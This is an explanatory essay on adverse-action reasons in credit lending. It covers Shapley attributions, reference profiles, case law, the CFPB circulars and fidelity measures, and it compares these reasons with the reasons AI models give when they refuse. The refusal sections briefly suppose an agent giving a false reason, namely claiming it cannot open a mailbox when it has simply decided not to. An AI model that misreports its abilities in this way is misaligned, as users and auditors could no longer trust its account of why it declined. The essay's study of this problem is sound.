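The applicant has high utilization and late payments, so her risk is 60. The reference profile has neither problem and a risk of 10, which leaves a gap of 50 to explain.

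We can turn the reference profile into the applicant's by changing one input at a time. If utilization changes first, the risk rises from 10 to 20, and late payments then raise it to 60, so utilization accounts for 10 of the gap and late payments for 40. If late payments change first, the risk rises from 10 to 30, and utilization then raises it to 60, so late payments account for 20 and utilization for 30.

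Neither order is more correct, so the Shapley value averages each factor's contribution across both. Utilization gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 and late payments get (40 + 20) / 2 = 30, which together make up the gap of 50. The notice would list late payments first.

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, derive this rule for a model *f* with two inputs. Write *D* for the denied applicant's values and *A* for the approved profile's values. The share of the first input is

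$$E_1=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[f(D_1,D_2)-f(A_1,D_2)\big]+\big[f(D_1,A_2)-f(A_1,A_2)\big]\Big\}$$

With utilization as the first input, this is half of (60 − 30) + (20 − 10), or 20.

With *n* inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order. Let *S* be a set of inputs that have already switched to the applicant's values, and let *f(S)* be the model's output at that stage, with all other inputs still at the reference values. The share of input *k* is

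$$E_k=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\,k}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{k\})-f(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* change before *k* does. Each added input doubles the number of combinations, so 10 inputs require 1,024 runs of the model and 20 require about a million. Nair and his co-authors still consider a million runs practical.

This version, called Baseline Shapley, fills in the missing values from one fixed profile. Other versions average over many possible values and can give different shares. Every version requires choosing comparison values to stand in for the inputs that have not yet changed.

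### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for their procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues. They demonstrated it on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. Each record had ten inputs, and the distribution of each input came from credit bureau data. They used a neural network to predict each applicant's chance of default, and constrained it so that more late payments or inquiries could never lower the prediction. An application failed if the predicted chance was above 25 percent.

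The procedure begins by grouping inputs that measure nearly the same thing. Three of the ten inputs concerned late payments, for example, and two concerned credit inquiries. Changing these separately could create impossible combinations, such as an account 60 days late in the last six months but none 30 days late in the last year, and the model's predictions for such combinations are unreliable. Grouping also makes the results easier to explain. Here it reduced the ten inputs to five groups: balances, credit age, utilization, late payments and inquiries.

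The next step is to choose a reference profile. Nair and colleagues say it is common to use the best or nearly best value of every input, but that a percentile, such as the median, is arguably more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point on the decision boundary, which would bring the method close to a counterfactual explanation. But the boundary is only an estimate, and a bank might struggle to explain to customers why each had a different reference. The method works with any of these, so Nair and colleagues leave the choice open. For their demonstration, they used the 75th percentile of each input, a favorable profile with a 1.6 percent chance of default.

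The bank then divides the gap between the applicant and the profile among the groups, and ranks the groups by their shares. Nair and colleagues measured the gap in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of no default. Credit models usually combine the effects of their inputs on this scale.

One of their denied applicants had a 29.4 percent chance of default. Credit age accounted for 59 percent of the gap and inquiries for 36 percent, so these would be the two reasons. Before grouping, the two inquiry inputs had shares of 31 and 6 percent. A second applicant had an 85.8 percent chance of default. Late payments accounted for 76 percent of this applicant's gap and credit age for 30 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because the applicant's balances slightly lowered the predicted risk.

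The first applicant's case shows how much the choice of reference profile matters. On the log-odds scale, the application was 3.24 above the reference profile but 0.22 above the cut-off, so only about 7 percent of the gap that the bank divided into shares lay between the applicant and approval. The rest lay between a borderline approval and a very safe customer. The shares are a sound explanation of why the applicant was riskier than that customer, but the applicant presumably wants to know why the bank said no.

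Even with a good reference profile, Shapley values can hide a useful reason because of how they divide joint effects. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilization together add 4 to an applicant's log odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 each to credit history and utilization, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries.

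But lowering utilization alone would remove the full 4, more than the applicant could gain by fixing either listed problem. If the credit bureau had reported her utilization wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone is the obvious remedy, but it fails in the opposite case, where either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. If both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement. They conclude that ranking by Shapley values makes sense if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of the gap, but that the regulation does not require that reading.

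### How often the leading reason changes

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how much the reference group matters. A gradient-boosted model adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper, which had objected to models of this type. These models' predictions move in small jumps, so two nearly identical applicants can land on opposite sides of the cut-off.

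Sudjianto and Burakov simulated the credit files so that they would know each applicant's true risk. Three hidden traits (financial stress, maturity as a borrower and eagerness for new credit) shaped six groups of characteristics:

- revolving credit, meaning card limits, balances and utilization
- delinquency, meaning late payments
- the age of the credit file
- recent inquiries and new accounts
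- installment loans
- public records

A formula then turned the characteristics into a chance of default. It included interactions, such as an extra penalty for high utilization combined with serious delinquency.

The researchers ran the simulation five times with 300,000 records each, declined the riskiest 20 percent and studied 400 declined applicants per run. They compared each declined applicant with 50 people who had just passed and averaged the resulting Shapley values. They chose the 50 either at random from everyone just inside the cut-off or by taking those most similar to the applicant according to the model's trees.

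The choice of comparison group affected the leading reason much more than errors in the model did. Comparing declined applicants with similar people instead of random people changed the leading reason for 32 percent of them. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same 50 people, changed it for about 7 percent. Using another company's software to build the model changed it for 3 to 6 percent.

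Both groups consisted of people who had barely passed, so the 32 percent arose within roughly one of the two approved comparisons. Sudjianto and Burakov did not compare applicants with the whole applicant pool. Switching to that comparison was enough to reverse the order in the invented scorecard above.

The changes largely canceled out in the totals. Delinquency was the leading reason for 57 percent of applicants with random comparisons and 51 percent with similar ones, while revolving credit rose from 26 to 33 percent. A regulator who saw only these totals would notice a modest shift and could easily miss that the leading reason changed for almost a third of applicants.

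In the most pronounced case, the applicant had one seriously late account and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. Of the people drawn at random, 54 percent had late payments, and their average utilization was also 53 percent. Compared with this group, delinquency was by far the largest reason for the applicant's result, and revolving credit slightly helped. The similar people all had late payments too, but they used only 27 percent of their limits on average. Compared with them, revolving credit was the largest reason, with a share almost twice that of delinquency.

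Under the random comparison, the same applicant's second reason, after delinquency, would have been the age of the credit file, although the oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov had built a formula in which young files carried less risk at high utilization, so an old file could count against someone. The notice could list this reason only as "length of credit history", and the applicant would assume that 24 years was too short.

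The 32 percent figure comes from simulated data with strong interactions, so the rate for real lenders could be quite different. Sudjianto and Burakov also analyzed real home-equity credit files, but did not report how often the reference group changed the leading reason in them. Still, a simpler model would not remove the problem, because the order of reasons reversed even in the invented scorecard, which has no interactions.

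### A comparison for an agent's refusal

A lender can compare a rejected applicant with people who barely passed, because it has their files. An AI agent usually has no passing score, so someone would have to decide which request to compare with the one it refused. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent refuses to send invoices only if the recipient is outside the company and the invoices show home addresses. If we compare the refusal with sending the same invoices to a colleague, the reason is the outside recipient. If we compare it with sending the accountant invoices that have no addresses, the reason is the addresses. Both reasons are true, and Shapley values would give them equal weight.

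The agent's reasons are easier to test than a lender's because a tester can change a single detail of the request and run it again in a copy of the mailbox, without having to find a real case that differs in just that way. The agent may not behave the same way each time, so the tester would need to run each version several times. Another person could repeat the test only if the record included the comparison. For example, "outside recipient" is hard to check by itself, but a tester could disprove "outside recipient; would have sent the same files to a colleague."

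## How specific a reason must be

A lender must state its principal reasons specifically. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, it can't just write that the applicant did not meet its "internal standards or policies" or that her score was too low. Both statements are true of nearly every denial, so she would learn only that the lender had turned her down.

The separate disclosures about credit reports and scores can't replace these reasons either. The score may be only part of what the lender considered. If the lender denied the loan because the credit report contained late payments, it must give late payments as the reason.

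The regulation therefore requires some specificity, but not much. Specificity here means how far a stated reason narrows down what the decision was based on. The CFPB still accepts "length of residence", even if the lender doesn't say whether the residence was too short or too long. The checklist on the Federal Reserve Board's sample form in the 1980s had the entry "too short a period of residence", so the Board let lenders give less detail than the form contained.

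The Board gave its clearest guidance on how narrowly a lender must name a factor in 1982, when it said that a lender that scores bank references and credit references separately must also separate them in its notices. The reason should therefore be as narrow as the factor the lender used. This works well for a scorecard, where every factor has its own row. But a lender that scores all references in one row can apparently use one broad phrase for them.

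### Three disputes over wording

Federal enforcers at first read the requirement strictly. In 1979, the retailer Montgomery Ward settled a lawsuit in which the government accused it of giving rejected applicants vague reasons, citing factors it had not used and leaving out factors it had considered. According to the Justice Department (1980), Ward agreed to pay $175,000 in penalties, send proper notices to the applicants affected and stop using zip codes to evaluate applications. The settlement also barred Ward from citing "insufficient credit references" without explaining what was wrong with them, even though the phrase came from a checklist that the Board had offered lenders as a safe way to comply.

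Later that year, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia considered a similar complaint in *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co.* (1979). Cherry, a white woman who lived in a mostly Black part of Atlanta, had applied for Amoco's gasoline credit card. Amoco turned her down, citing "level of income", "type of bank references" and "our credit experience in your immediate geographical area". She sued, arguing that the first two reasons were false, misleading or too vague. She also argued that the third amounted to racial discrimination, because Amoco judged areas by zip code and Atlanta's housing was segregated.

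The judge refused Amoco's request to end the case without a trial. She held that Cherry could sue over discrimination against Black applicants because it had kept her from getting the card too, and that her complaint about vague reasons was a valid legal claim. But the judge did not decide whether the wording was specific enough. The reason about Cherry's area was by far the most useful one in the letter. She could investigate and challenge it, as the senators had hoped when they described reasons as a deterrent to discrimination.

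The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the wording of a denial reason in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983). Terry Fischl had applied to borrow $12,000 toward a $15,000 BMW. GMAC, General Motors' lending company, thought his credit history was too short and, not counting his mortgage, found no record of regular monthly payments as large as the ones he would owe on the car. It turned him down with a form letter that gave a single reason, "credit references are insufficient".

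The trial court accepted GMAC's stated reason, "credit references are insufficient," because the Board's checklist had nearly the same phrase, "insufficient credit references." The Fifth Circuit reversed, arguing that the checklist's phrase suggests too few references, while GMAC's suggests that something is wrong with them. This is a thin distinction, since GMAC had only reordered the words.

The court's other argument was much better. Even if the two phrases meant the same, Fischl had no way of knowing what would have been sufficient, and a GMAC employee admitted at trial that the phrase could cover many things. He therefore couldn't improve his application, correct mistakes or protect himself against discrimination. His credit report mistakenly listed one of his current jobs as a past job, and a Sears account in good standing as an inquiry. GMAC gave him fuller reasons when he phoned,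 but the court held that this did not make up for the letter.

In *Higgins v. J.C. Penney* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled for the lender. Penney had denied Sara Higgins a store credit card. When she asked why, it cited her low score and listed "credit bureau/delinquent history", "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references". She wrote twice more for details, and each time Penney sent a form letter that added little. Penney had not told her that its scoring system marked her down for having a savings account but no checking account, and for having no major bank card or gas card.

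The judge called it a close question and wrote that he would probably have ruled for Higgins without the Board's regulations. He had little difficulty with the reason about delinquency, because Higgins had disputed it in her letters and so had evidently understood it. He reasoned that she could also tell what the phrase about bank accounts referred to, because she knew she had only a savings account. He refused to follow *Fischl* because doing so would make lenders copy the checklist word for word, and because *Fischl* contradicted the Board's rule that lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

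The Fifth Circuit wanted applicants to learn enough about the lender's standard to meet it, while the Missouri judge was satisfied if they could tell which part of their application to look at. His approach fits the regulation better, because Fischl's complaint that he did not know what counted as "sufficient" applies just as well to "length of residence", a reason the Board expressly allowed.

Even so, GMAC deserved to lose under either approach. It had two specific factors in mind, a short credit history and the lack of comparable monthly payments, and its letter named neither. Penney's reason, "type of bank accounts," was unhelpful, but it named something Penney scored.

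The checklist in the CFPB's current form C-1 improves on this by listing "insufficient number of credit references" and "unacceptable type of credit references" separately. An applicant can now tell whether the problem was the number or the type of references, but not which types the lender accepts.

### The circulars on complex models

The Board wrote its examples for lenders that scored about a dozen familiar facts. A machine-learning model may use hundreds of inputs, including some that applicants would not expect. The CFPB addressed these models in two circulars, which explain its views on existing law to the agencies that enforce it and do not bind lenders.

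In Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, the bureau explained that a lender owes specific reasons however complicated its model is. Not understanding the model well enough to give reasons is no excuse. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) then dealt with the wording. It repeated that a lender may not tick the nearest entry on the checklist, and gave two examples of reasons that would probably be too vague:

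- A model turns down an applicant because of her profession, and the lender gives "insufficient projected income" as the reason. The lender may believe that her profession affects her future income, but the factor it used was the profession.
- A lender cuts a cardholder's credit limit because of where he shops, and cites "purchasing history". It would probably have to give details, such as the type of shop or the goods he bought.

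The shopping example resembles a case that the circular cites. In a 2008 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The American Bankers Association did not object to the basic rule, and wrote to the bureau that banks understood they could not use inaccurate reasons from the form. But it complained that the bureau had not consulted the industry, and warned that guidance written this way might not survive a change of administration.

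Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), two lawyers at Covington & Burling, went further. In *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, they argued that the shopping example contradicted the bureau's own commentary. They reasoned that if a lender may write "length of residence" without further detail, it should be able to write "purchasing history". They also thought the bureau was inventing a higher standard for complex models, although its 2022 circular had promised the same standard for all. They saw the new circular as part of a wider hostility to new technology.

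The contradiction is smaller than they suggest. "Purchases at pawn shops" names a factor without explaining why the lender dislikes pawn shops or how many purchases are too many. If the model scores those purchases separately, the lender already has to name them under the Board's example about bank references. The bureau also sensibly argued in a footnote that, because lenders don't have to explain how a factor relates to credit risk, naming it precisely may matter even more when the connection isn't obvious.

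But Mogilnicki and Stein have a point about the standard. The bureau wrote that specificity was "particularly important" for complex algorithms, and a lender could easily take this to mean that the rules were stricter for such algorithms. The commentary also leaves one difficult case open. Suppose a lender's model uses only a "spending pattern" score, which the lender buys from another company that calculated it from thousands of purchases. The lender could argue that "spending pattern" is the most specific reason it can give. The circular would have pushed the lender to find out which purchases had lowered the score.

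### What the 2025 withdrawal changed

On May 12, 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau gave the same general reasons for all of them. It now wanted to issue guidance only when this was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and it did not think reliance on nonbinding guidance justified keeping it. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars.

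NCLC (2025), the National Consumer Law Center, points out that the bureau did not criticize any particular interpretation in the notice, and that the statute, the regulation and the official commentary stayed the same. The main requirements on specificity now stand as follows:

| Still in the regulation or official commentary | Withdrawn with the circulars |
|---|---|
| Reasons must be specific and accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. | The explicit statement that a complex or poorly understood model is no excuse |
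| "Internal standards or policies" and a failing score are not sufficient reasons. | The example of the applicant's profession |
| Ticking the closest entry on the form is not enough if it isn't the real factor. | The example of "purchasing history" |
| The lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt. | |

A lender that denies credit with a machine-learning model must still give specific reasons, because nothing in the regulation exempts it. But the bureau has withdrawn its advice on what counts as specific for unusual data. The lender also faces less risk of enforcement by the bureau, which announced that it would not prioritize enforcing the withdrawn guidance. Applicants can still sue, as Fischl and Higgins did.

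It is hard to predict how a court would now rule on "purchasing history". In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. *Higgins* is therefore a less reliable guide, since the judge ruled for Penney largely out of deference to the Board. But Congress expressly asked the Board to write these rules, so the regulation should still carry considerable weight. NCLC also expects the reasoning in the withdrawn circulars to remain useful, because judges look for the best reading of a law and can adopt a good argument from any source.

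### How much a code narrows things down

The courts had to judge vagueness by feel, but information theory offers a rough way to measure it. If a reason code fits a share *p* of all denials, then learning that it fits a particular denial provides

$$I=\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

bits of information. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, like the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question. A code that fits 60 percent of denials carries about 0.7 bits. A code that fits 1 in 32 carries 5 bits, because halving 32 five times leaves 1.

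Suppose an auditor has a lender's files on 960 denials. The code that fits 60 percent of them would leave her with 576 files that might have been denied for that reason, while the code that fits 1 in 32 would leave 30. "You did not meet our standards" fits all 960 and so carries no information, which is a good reason for the regulation to ban it.

The same calculation indicates where a list of codes most needs work. Suppose a lender gives one code per denial. It uses one broad code for 60 percent of denials and eight narrower codes for 5 percent each. The average information per denial is

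$$H=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}$$

which comes to about 2.2 bits here. If the lender splits the broad code into four equally common ones, the average rises to 3.4 bits. Splitting one of the narrow codes into four would add only 0.1. The lender should therefore start with its most common code, and this applies equally to an "other" code in a public database if lenders use it often.

The measure can also be applied to the Board's decision to let lenders leave out the direction of a factor. Suppose 99 out of 100 applicants denied for length of residence had moved too recently. Adding "too short" would tell them almost nothing (0.01 bits), because they would have guessed it. But the hundredth applicant, whose long residence counted against her, would learn 6.6 bits from "too long", and without those words she would probably draw the wrong conclusion. Her case resembles that of the simulated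 applicant whose 24-year-old credit file hurt the application. The Board's rule does little harm with an ordinary scorecard, where longer is nearly always better, but it can mislead people when a model combines factors in unexpected ways.

These figures depend only on how common a code is, so they set an upper limit on what the applicant learns about the decision. A lender that picked at random from 32 codes would appear to provide 5 bits each time, although its reasons would have nothing to do with its decisions. How much a code helps also depends on what the applicant already knows. "Type of bank accounts" might mean something to a person with only a savings account, but a person with four different accounts would not know which one was the problem.

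### Reasons in AI refusals

AI refusals can be as vague as GMAC's letter. In their study of harmful prompts, Li and colleagues also sorted the non-compliant replies into four categories by the reason given. Ethics-based replies describe the request as harmful, improper or illegal. Policy-based replies cite the model's rules or guidelines, capacity-based replies state that the model lacks some ability, tool or information, and bare replies give no real reason.

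The table gives the share of each kind and how it would fare under the credit rule. The sample wordings are invented.

| Kind of reason | Share of replies | Sample wording | Would it pass the credit rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics-based | 70% | "That would be harmful." | Only if the model names the harm |
| Bare | 23% | "I can't help with that." | No |
| Policy-based | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow that." | Only if the model names the rule |
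| Capacity-based | 1% | "I have no access to that mailbox." | Yes, if it is true |

A refusal with no reason is not enough, since even a lender that withholds its reasons at first must give them on request. "My guidelines don't allow that" also fails, because it is almost the same as the "internal standards or policies" that Regulation B rejects as a reason. The model could instead name the rule, such as a ban on sending files outside the company. Saying that a safety filter blocked the request is no better than telling a loan applicant only that their score was too low, because the user learns what stopped the request but not what was wrong with it.

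Reasons that cite an inability, such as being unable to open a mailbox, look the most specific, but they are suspicious when they accompany a refusal. Such a reason is false if the agent can open the mailbox but has decided not to. If an administrator withheld access as a matter of policy, the reason is true, but the explanation should tell the user about the policy.

The ethics-based replies are the hardest to assess. "That would be harmful" is as vague as "credit references are insufficient", while "these are instructions for injuring someone" identifies the problem. Li and colleagues did not sort ethical reasons by precision, so their results don't show how many of the 70 percent would pass. At least 23 percent of all replies would fail, or at least 29 percent if none of the policy-based replies named a rule.

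The mix of reasons varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92 percent of its refusals, while 92 percent of GPT-4o's were bare. Two older Llama models also gave mostly bare refusals, which Li and colleagues suspect resulted from cruder safety training. If so, the problem may be shrinking. But the prompts were all harmful, so an ethical objection was usually available. An agent doing office work would more often run into company rules and missing permissions, where it would naturally give the kind of policy-based reason that credit law rejects.

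People can apply the four categories consistently. Two of the researchers independently coded 100 replies and agreed on the kind of reason every time. The team had revised the categories after three rounds of practice, which presumably helped. GPT-5.5 then coded all 3,200 replies. On the 77 sample replies that gave or should have given a reason for not complying, it matched the researchers' final answer 72 times. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched GPT-5.5 about as often.

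A reliable category can still provide little information. Knowing that a refusal was ethics-based provides only about 0.5 bits, compared with an average of 1.2 bits across all four kinds. For Claude Opus 4.6, it provides barely 0.1 bits. The replies usually contain more detail, but an auditor who had only the category could not tell a refusal to explain a weapon from a refusal to write an insult.

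Narrower categories would be more informative but probably harder to apply. Li and colleagues also coded finer features of style, such as whether the model steered the user toward a morally better alternative. GPT-5.5 agreed with the researchers on that feature only 81 percent of the time, and the two AI judges often disagreed with each other. These results concern style, and a narrow reason such as "recipient outside the company" may be easier to recognize than moral steering. Still, anyone who writes a list of 32 codes should test whether different people choose the same code for the same refusal.

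The bookkeeper's agent gave a better reason than most of these examples. It said it could not share personal information outside the company, which identifies both the type of content and the recipient. That reason would probably pass under the approach in *Higgins*, since the bookkeeper knows to look through the invoices for personal details. It might not pass under *Fischl*, because she can't tell whether to remove names, home addresses or bank details.

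If the agent used a program that checks for each type of detail separately, then under the Board's example about bank references it would have to write "home addresses" instead of "personal information". A language model that just reads the invoices and decides has no such list of factors, so someone would have to decide in advance how specific its reason should be.

### When a vague refusal may be better

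There are good arguments for leaving some refusals vague. An exact reason might help someone get a harmful request through, and it can also reveal what the refusal was meant to protect. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the agent for a colleague's expense claims, and the agent declines because one of them is for a medical treatment. If the agent gives that reason, it discloses the private fact. Lenders rarely have this problem, because the facts in an application are usually about the applicant herself.

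Exact reasons can also hurt people in distress. Li and colleagues found that about 40 percent of refusals in conversations about suicide and self-harm included a negative judgment of the request, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. In other conversations, models suggested that the user might be mentally ill or have violent urges. A refusal that lists the words that triggered it and what the model inferred from them could make someone feel accused. A short refusal with an offer of help would be kinder, even though it wouldn't be specific enough for the credit rule.

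However, the evidence on how users react mostly favors giving reasons. Li and colleagues did not test this, but they cite earlier studies in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. In one, users preferred general information without the dangerous details to a flat refusal. A model can often help in this way without explaining exactly where its limits are.

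Letting the agent decide freely when to be vague would also be a mistake, since it could treat every awkward refusal as sensitive. The company that runs the agent could instead specify when a broad reason is acceptable and have the agent mention that it is leaving something out. The exact reason could go into a restricted log. The bookkeeper would then read only that one claim contains confidential information about someone else, while an auditor with access to the log could check whether it did.

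## Whether reasons match the scoring model

A lender can name a specific, checkable factor and still misdescribe its decision. Suppose it tells an applicant that it denied her credit because of six recent inquiries, when its scorecard gave her full marks for inquiries and deducted points for late payments. Fidelity, which some researchers call faithfulness, is how accurately a stated reason reflects what produced the decision. A vague reason can have high fidelity but be of little use to the applicant, as "credit history" would have been here.

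Regulation B requires reasons to be accurate as well as specific. The CFPB's official commentary requires them to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A notice can break this rule by naming a factor that did not matter or by omitting one that did, and the government accused Montgomery Ward of both.

Fidelity is also different from fairness. If Amoco marked Cherry down for where she lived, then the reason it gave her about its credit experience in her area was faithful, whether or not Amoco was allowed to use that factor. A faithful reason can also rest on wrong facts. If a model counts a stranger's late payments against an applicant, "late payments" still accurately describes what the model did.

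For a scorecard, a lender can check whether the reasons match the model with arithmetic alone. For a model that uses hundreds of inputs, the lender usually runs a second program to work out which inputs mattered, and that program can be wrong. In a 2022 circular on complex models, since withdrawn, the CFPB reminded lenders to validate such programs. But it did not specify a validation method or an accuracy threshold, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023).

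### A test on 3,000 rejected applicants

For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Stanford professors Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab to test how well these programs perform, including both commercial tools and free, open-source ones. They knew of no other independent public evaluation of this kind for consumer lending. JPMorgan Chase, the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth and the investment firm Flourish Ventures funded the study. The vendors took part voluntarily, and the published results do not name them.

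The researchers built their own models from credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The models predicted whether each person would seriously default within two years. One, a logistic regression, used 44 inputs and added up their weighted values much as a scorecard adds points. The two complex models, a gradient-boosted model and a neural network, each used 652 inputs.

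Blattner and Spiess then drew 3,000 people to whom the gradient-boosted model gave more than a 10 percent chance of default, and treated them as rejected. For each person, every tool had to name four "drivers", the inputs most responsible for the bad prediction. Five companies and four open-source tools supplied answers, using two main techniques:

- Six tools used SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values. Four of them picked the inputs that had raised the predicted risk most. The other two picked the inputs with the largest effect in either direction, so they could list something that had counted in the applicant's favor.
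- Three tools used LIME, which varies the applicant's data slightly, records how the model responds and fits a simple linear model to those responses.

Nobody knew the true drivers, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly. In the nearest-neighbor test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the rejected one on the four drivers and checked whether the model would have approved that person. If so, something other than the four drivers must have mattered. In the perturbation test, they changed the four drivers, in the applicant's favor where possible, and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell. For comparison, they also ran both tests on four randomly chosen inputs.

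The averages were as follows:

| Model | How the four inputs were picked | Matching applicants the model would approve | Change in predicted chance of default | Rejected applicants who would pass after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex | LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex | At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | SHAP, largest increases in risk | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
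| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic regression | At random | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP clearly did better than LIME when it picked the inputs that had raised the risk. LIME was barely better than chance in the nearest-neighbor test, and changing the inputs it named tended to make the prediction slightly worse. SHAP tools that ignored whether an input raised or lowered the risk fell in between, with the model approving 15 to 24 percent of the matching applicants. A lender could lose much of the tool's accuracy through that one setting without realizing it, because the notices would look just as plausible.

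Inputs in credit files are highly correlated, so the researchers also compared each driver with the input most closely correlated with it. Changing the drivers identified by the four best SHAP tools always lowered the predicted risk more than changing the correlated inputs did. For LIME, this was true only about 56 percent of the time.

These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that the four drivers caused the rejections. People who match on four inputs are usually similar in other related ways, so the 4 percent figure partly reflects those other similarities. When the perturbation test changed only the drivers, the effects were modest even for the best tools, and most of the 3,000 would still have been rejected. Some were far above the 10 percent threshold, and any four of the model's 652 inputs may have little effect on its prediction. Blattner and Spiess therefore claim only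 that some tools are better than others and better than chance.

For the logistic regression, SHAP did better than LIME in the nearest-neighbor test but worse in the perturbation test, so it is unclear which tool was more faithful.

### Why fidelity has no single measure

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are to be expected because a bare list of factors is ambiguous. "Late payments and inquiries" might mean that these two problems were enough to produce the denial by themselves, or that the denial depended on them, so the applicant would have done much better without them. Either claim can be true while the other is false.

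Each claim has a standard measure, which other researchers introduced in 2020 for models that classify text. Let *s(x)* be the model's score for applicant *x*, with a higher score favoring denial, and let *R* be the set of factors that the notice names. The first measure, sufficiency, keeps the named factors and removes everything else:

$$\text{Sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

A low number is good here, because it means that the named factors alone nearly reproduce the original score. Comprehensiveness removes the named factors and keeps everything else:

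$$\text{Comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the named factors are removed, so a higher number is better. In credit, "removing" a factor means replacing the applicant's value with one from a reference profile. The nearest-neighbor test resembles sufficiency, since it keeps the named factors fixed while the rest of the application varies. The perturbation test is closer to comprehensiveness.

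Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example explains a score of 20 from a small model with four yes-or-no inputs. An explanation naming the second and third inputs has a sufficiency of 13 and a comprehensiveness of 15, while one naming the third and fourth has a sufficiency of 14 and a comprehensiveness of 19. Lower is better for sufficiency and higher is better for comprehensiveness, so the first explanation ranks higher on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness.

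A third measure, infidelity, checks whether an explanation's importance numbers correctly predict how the score moves when inputs change. One explanation has a perfect result because its numbers exactly predict the effect of changing each input by itself. Yet its top two inputs do worse than the other two pairs on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

Their credit example shows the disagreement more clearly. A short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the log odds, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, for a total of 9.5. A two-reason notice based on Shapley values names late payments and inquiries.

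Keeping only the notice's two reasons, late payments and inquiries, leaves 5.5 of the 9.5, so its sufficiency, the shortfall, is 4. Removing them takes away 5.5, which is its comprehensiveness. If the notice lists utilization instead of inquiries, keeping only its two reasons leaves 3, because high utilization does no harm without a short history, and sufficiency worsens to 6.5. But removing them takes away 3 for the late payments and 4 for the joint effect of high utilization and a short history, so comprehensiveness improves to 7.

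In the opposite case, either a short history or high utilization is enough to trigger the penalty of 4, and having both adds nothing more. The same two measures then give very different results:

| Reasons in the notice | Sufficiency if both are needed | Comprehensiveness if both are needed | Sufficiency if either is enough | Comprehensiveness if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | **4** | 5.5 | 4 | **5.5** |
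| Late payments, utilization | 6.5 | **7** | **2.5** | 3 |
| Credit history, utilization | 5.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |

Bold marks the best notice in each column. When both problems are needed for the penalty, a notice that mentions utilization does better on comprehensiveness but not on sufficiency. When either problem is enough, it does better on sufficiency but not on comprehensiveness. The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, so the lender would send the same notice both times, even though lowering utilization alone would remove 4 points in the first case and none in the second.

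Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone misses the penalty when either problem is enough to trigger it. The ranking also misleads when the penalty requires both problems. In that case, credit history and utilization each get the full 4 and take both places in the notice. But an applicant who fixed both would gain only 4 in total, because the first repair removes the whole penalty. She would have gained 5.5 by fixing late payments and inquiries instead.

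A missed penalty could hide discrimination. Suppose a model applies the same penalty if an applicant lives in a certain zip code, has a short credit history, or both. If both are true of an applicant, changing her zip code alone would not improve her score, so a lender that tested single changes could leave the zip code out of the notice. Sufficiency would identify it, because the zip code is enough to trigger the penalty. Comprehensiveness is better at finding an error whose correction would remove a penalty that applies only when factors occur together. Congress wanted notices to deter discrimination and help people correct mistakes, so lenders have good reason to check their notices with both measures.

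Shanklin and colleagues argue that fidelity is not a matter of taste. They analyzed eight published measures and found that all of them judge an explanation by how the model behaves, but test different things about that behavior. More data would not make the measures' results converge, whereas it would if they were noisy readings of one quantity. But once someone specifies the claim and the comparison, an explanation can be wrong. The lender should therefore record which claim its reasons make, which the regulation does not currently require.

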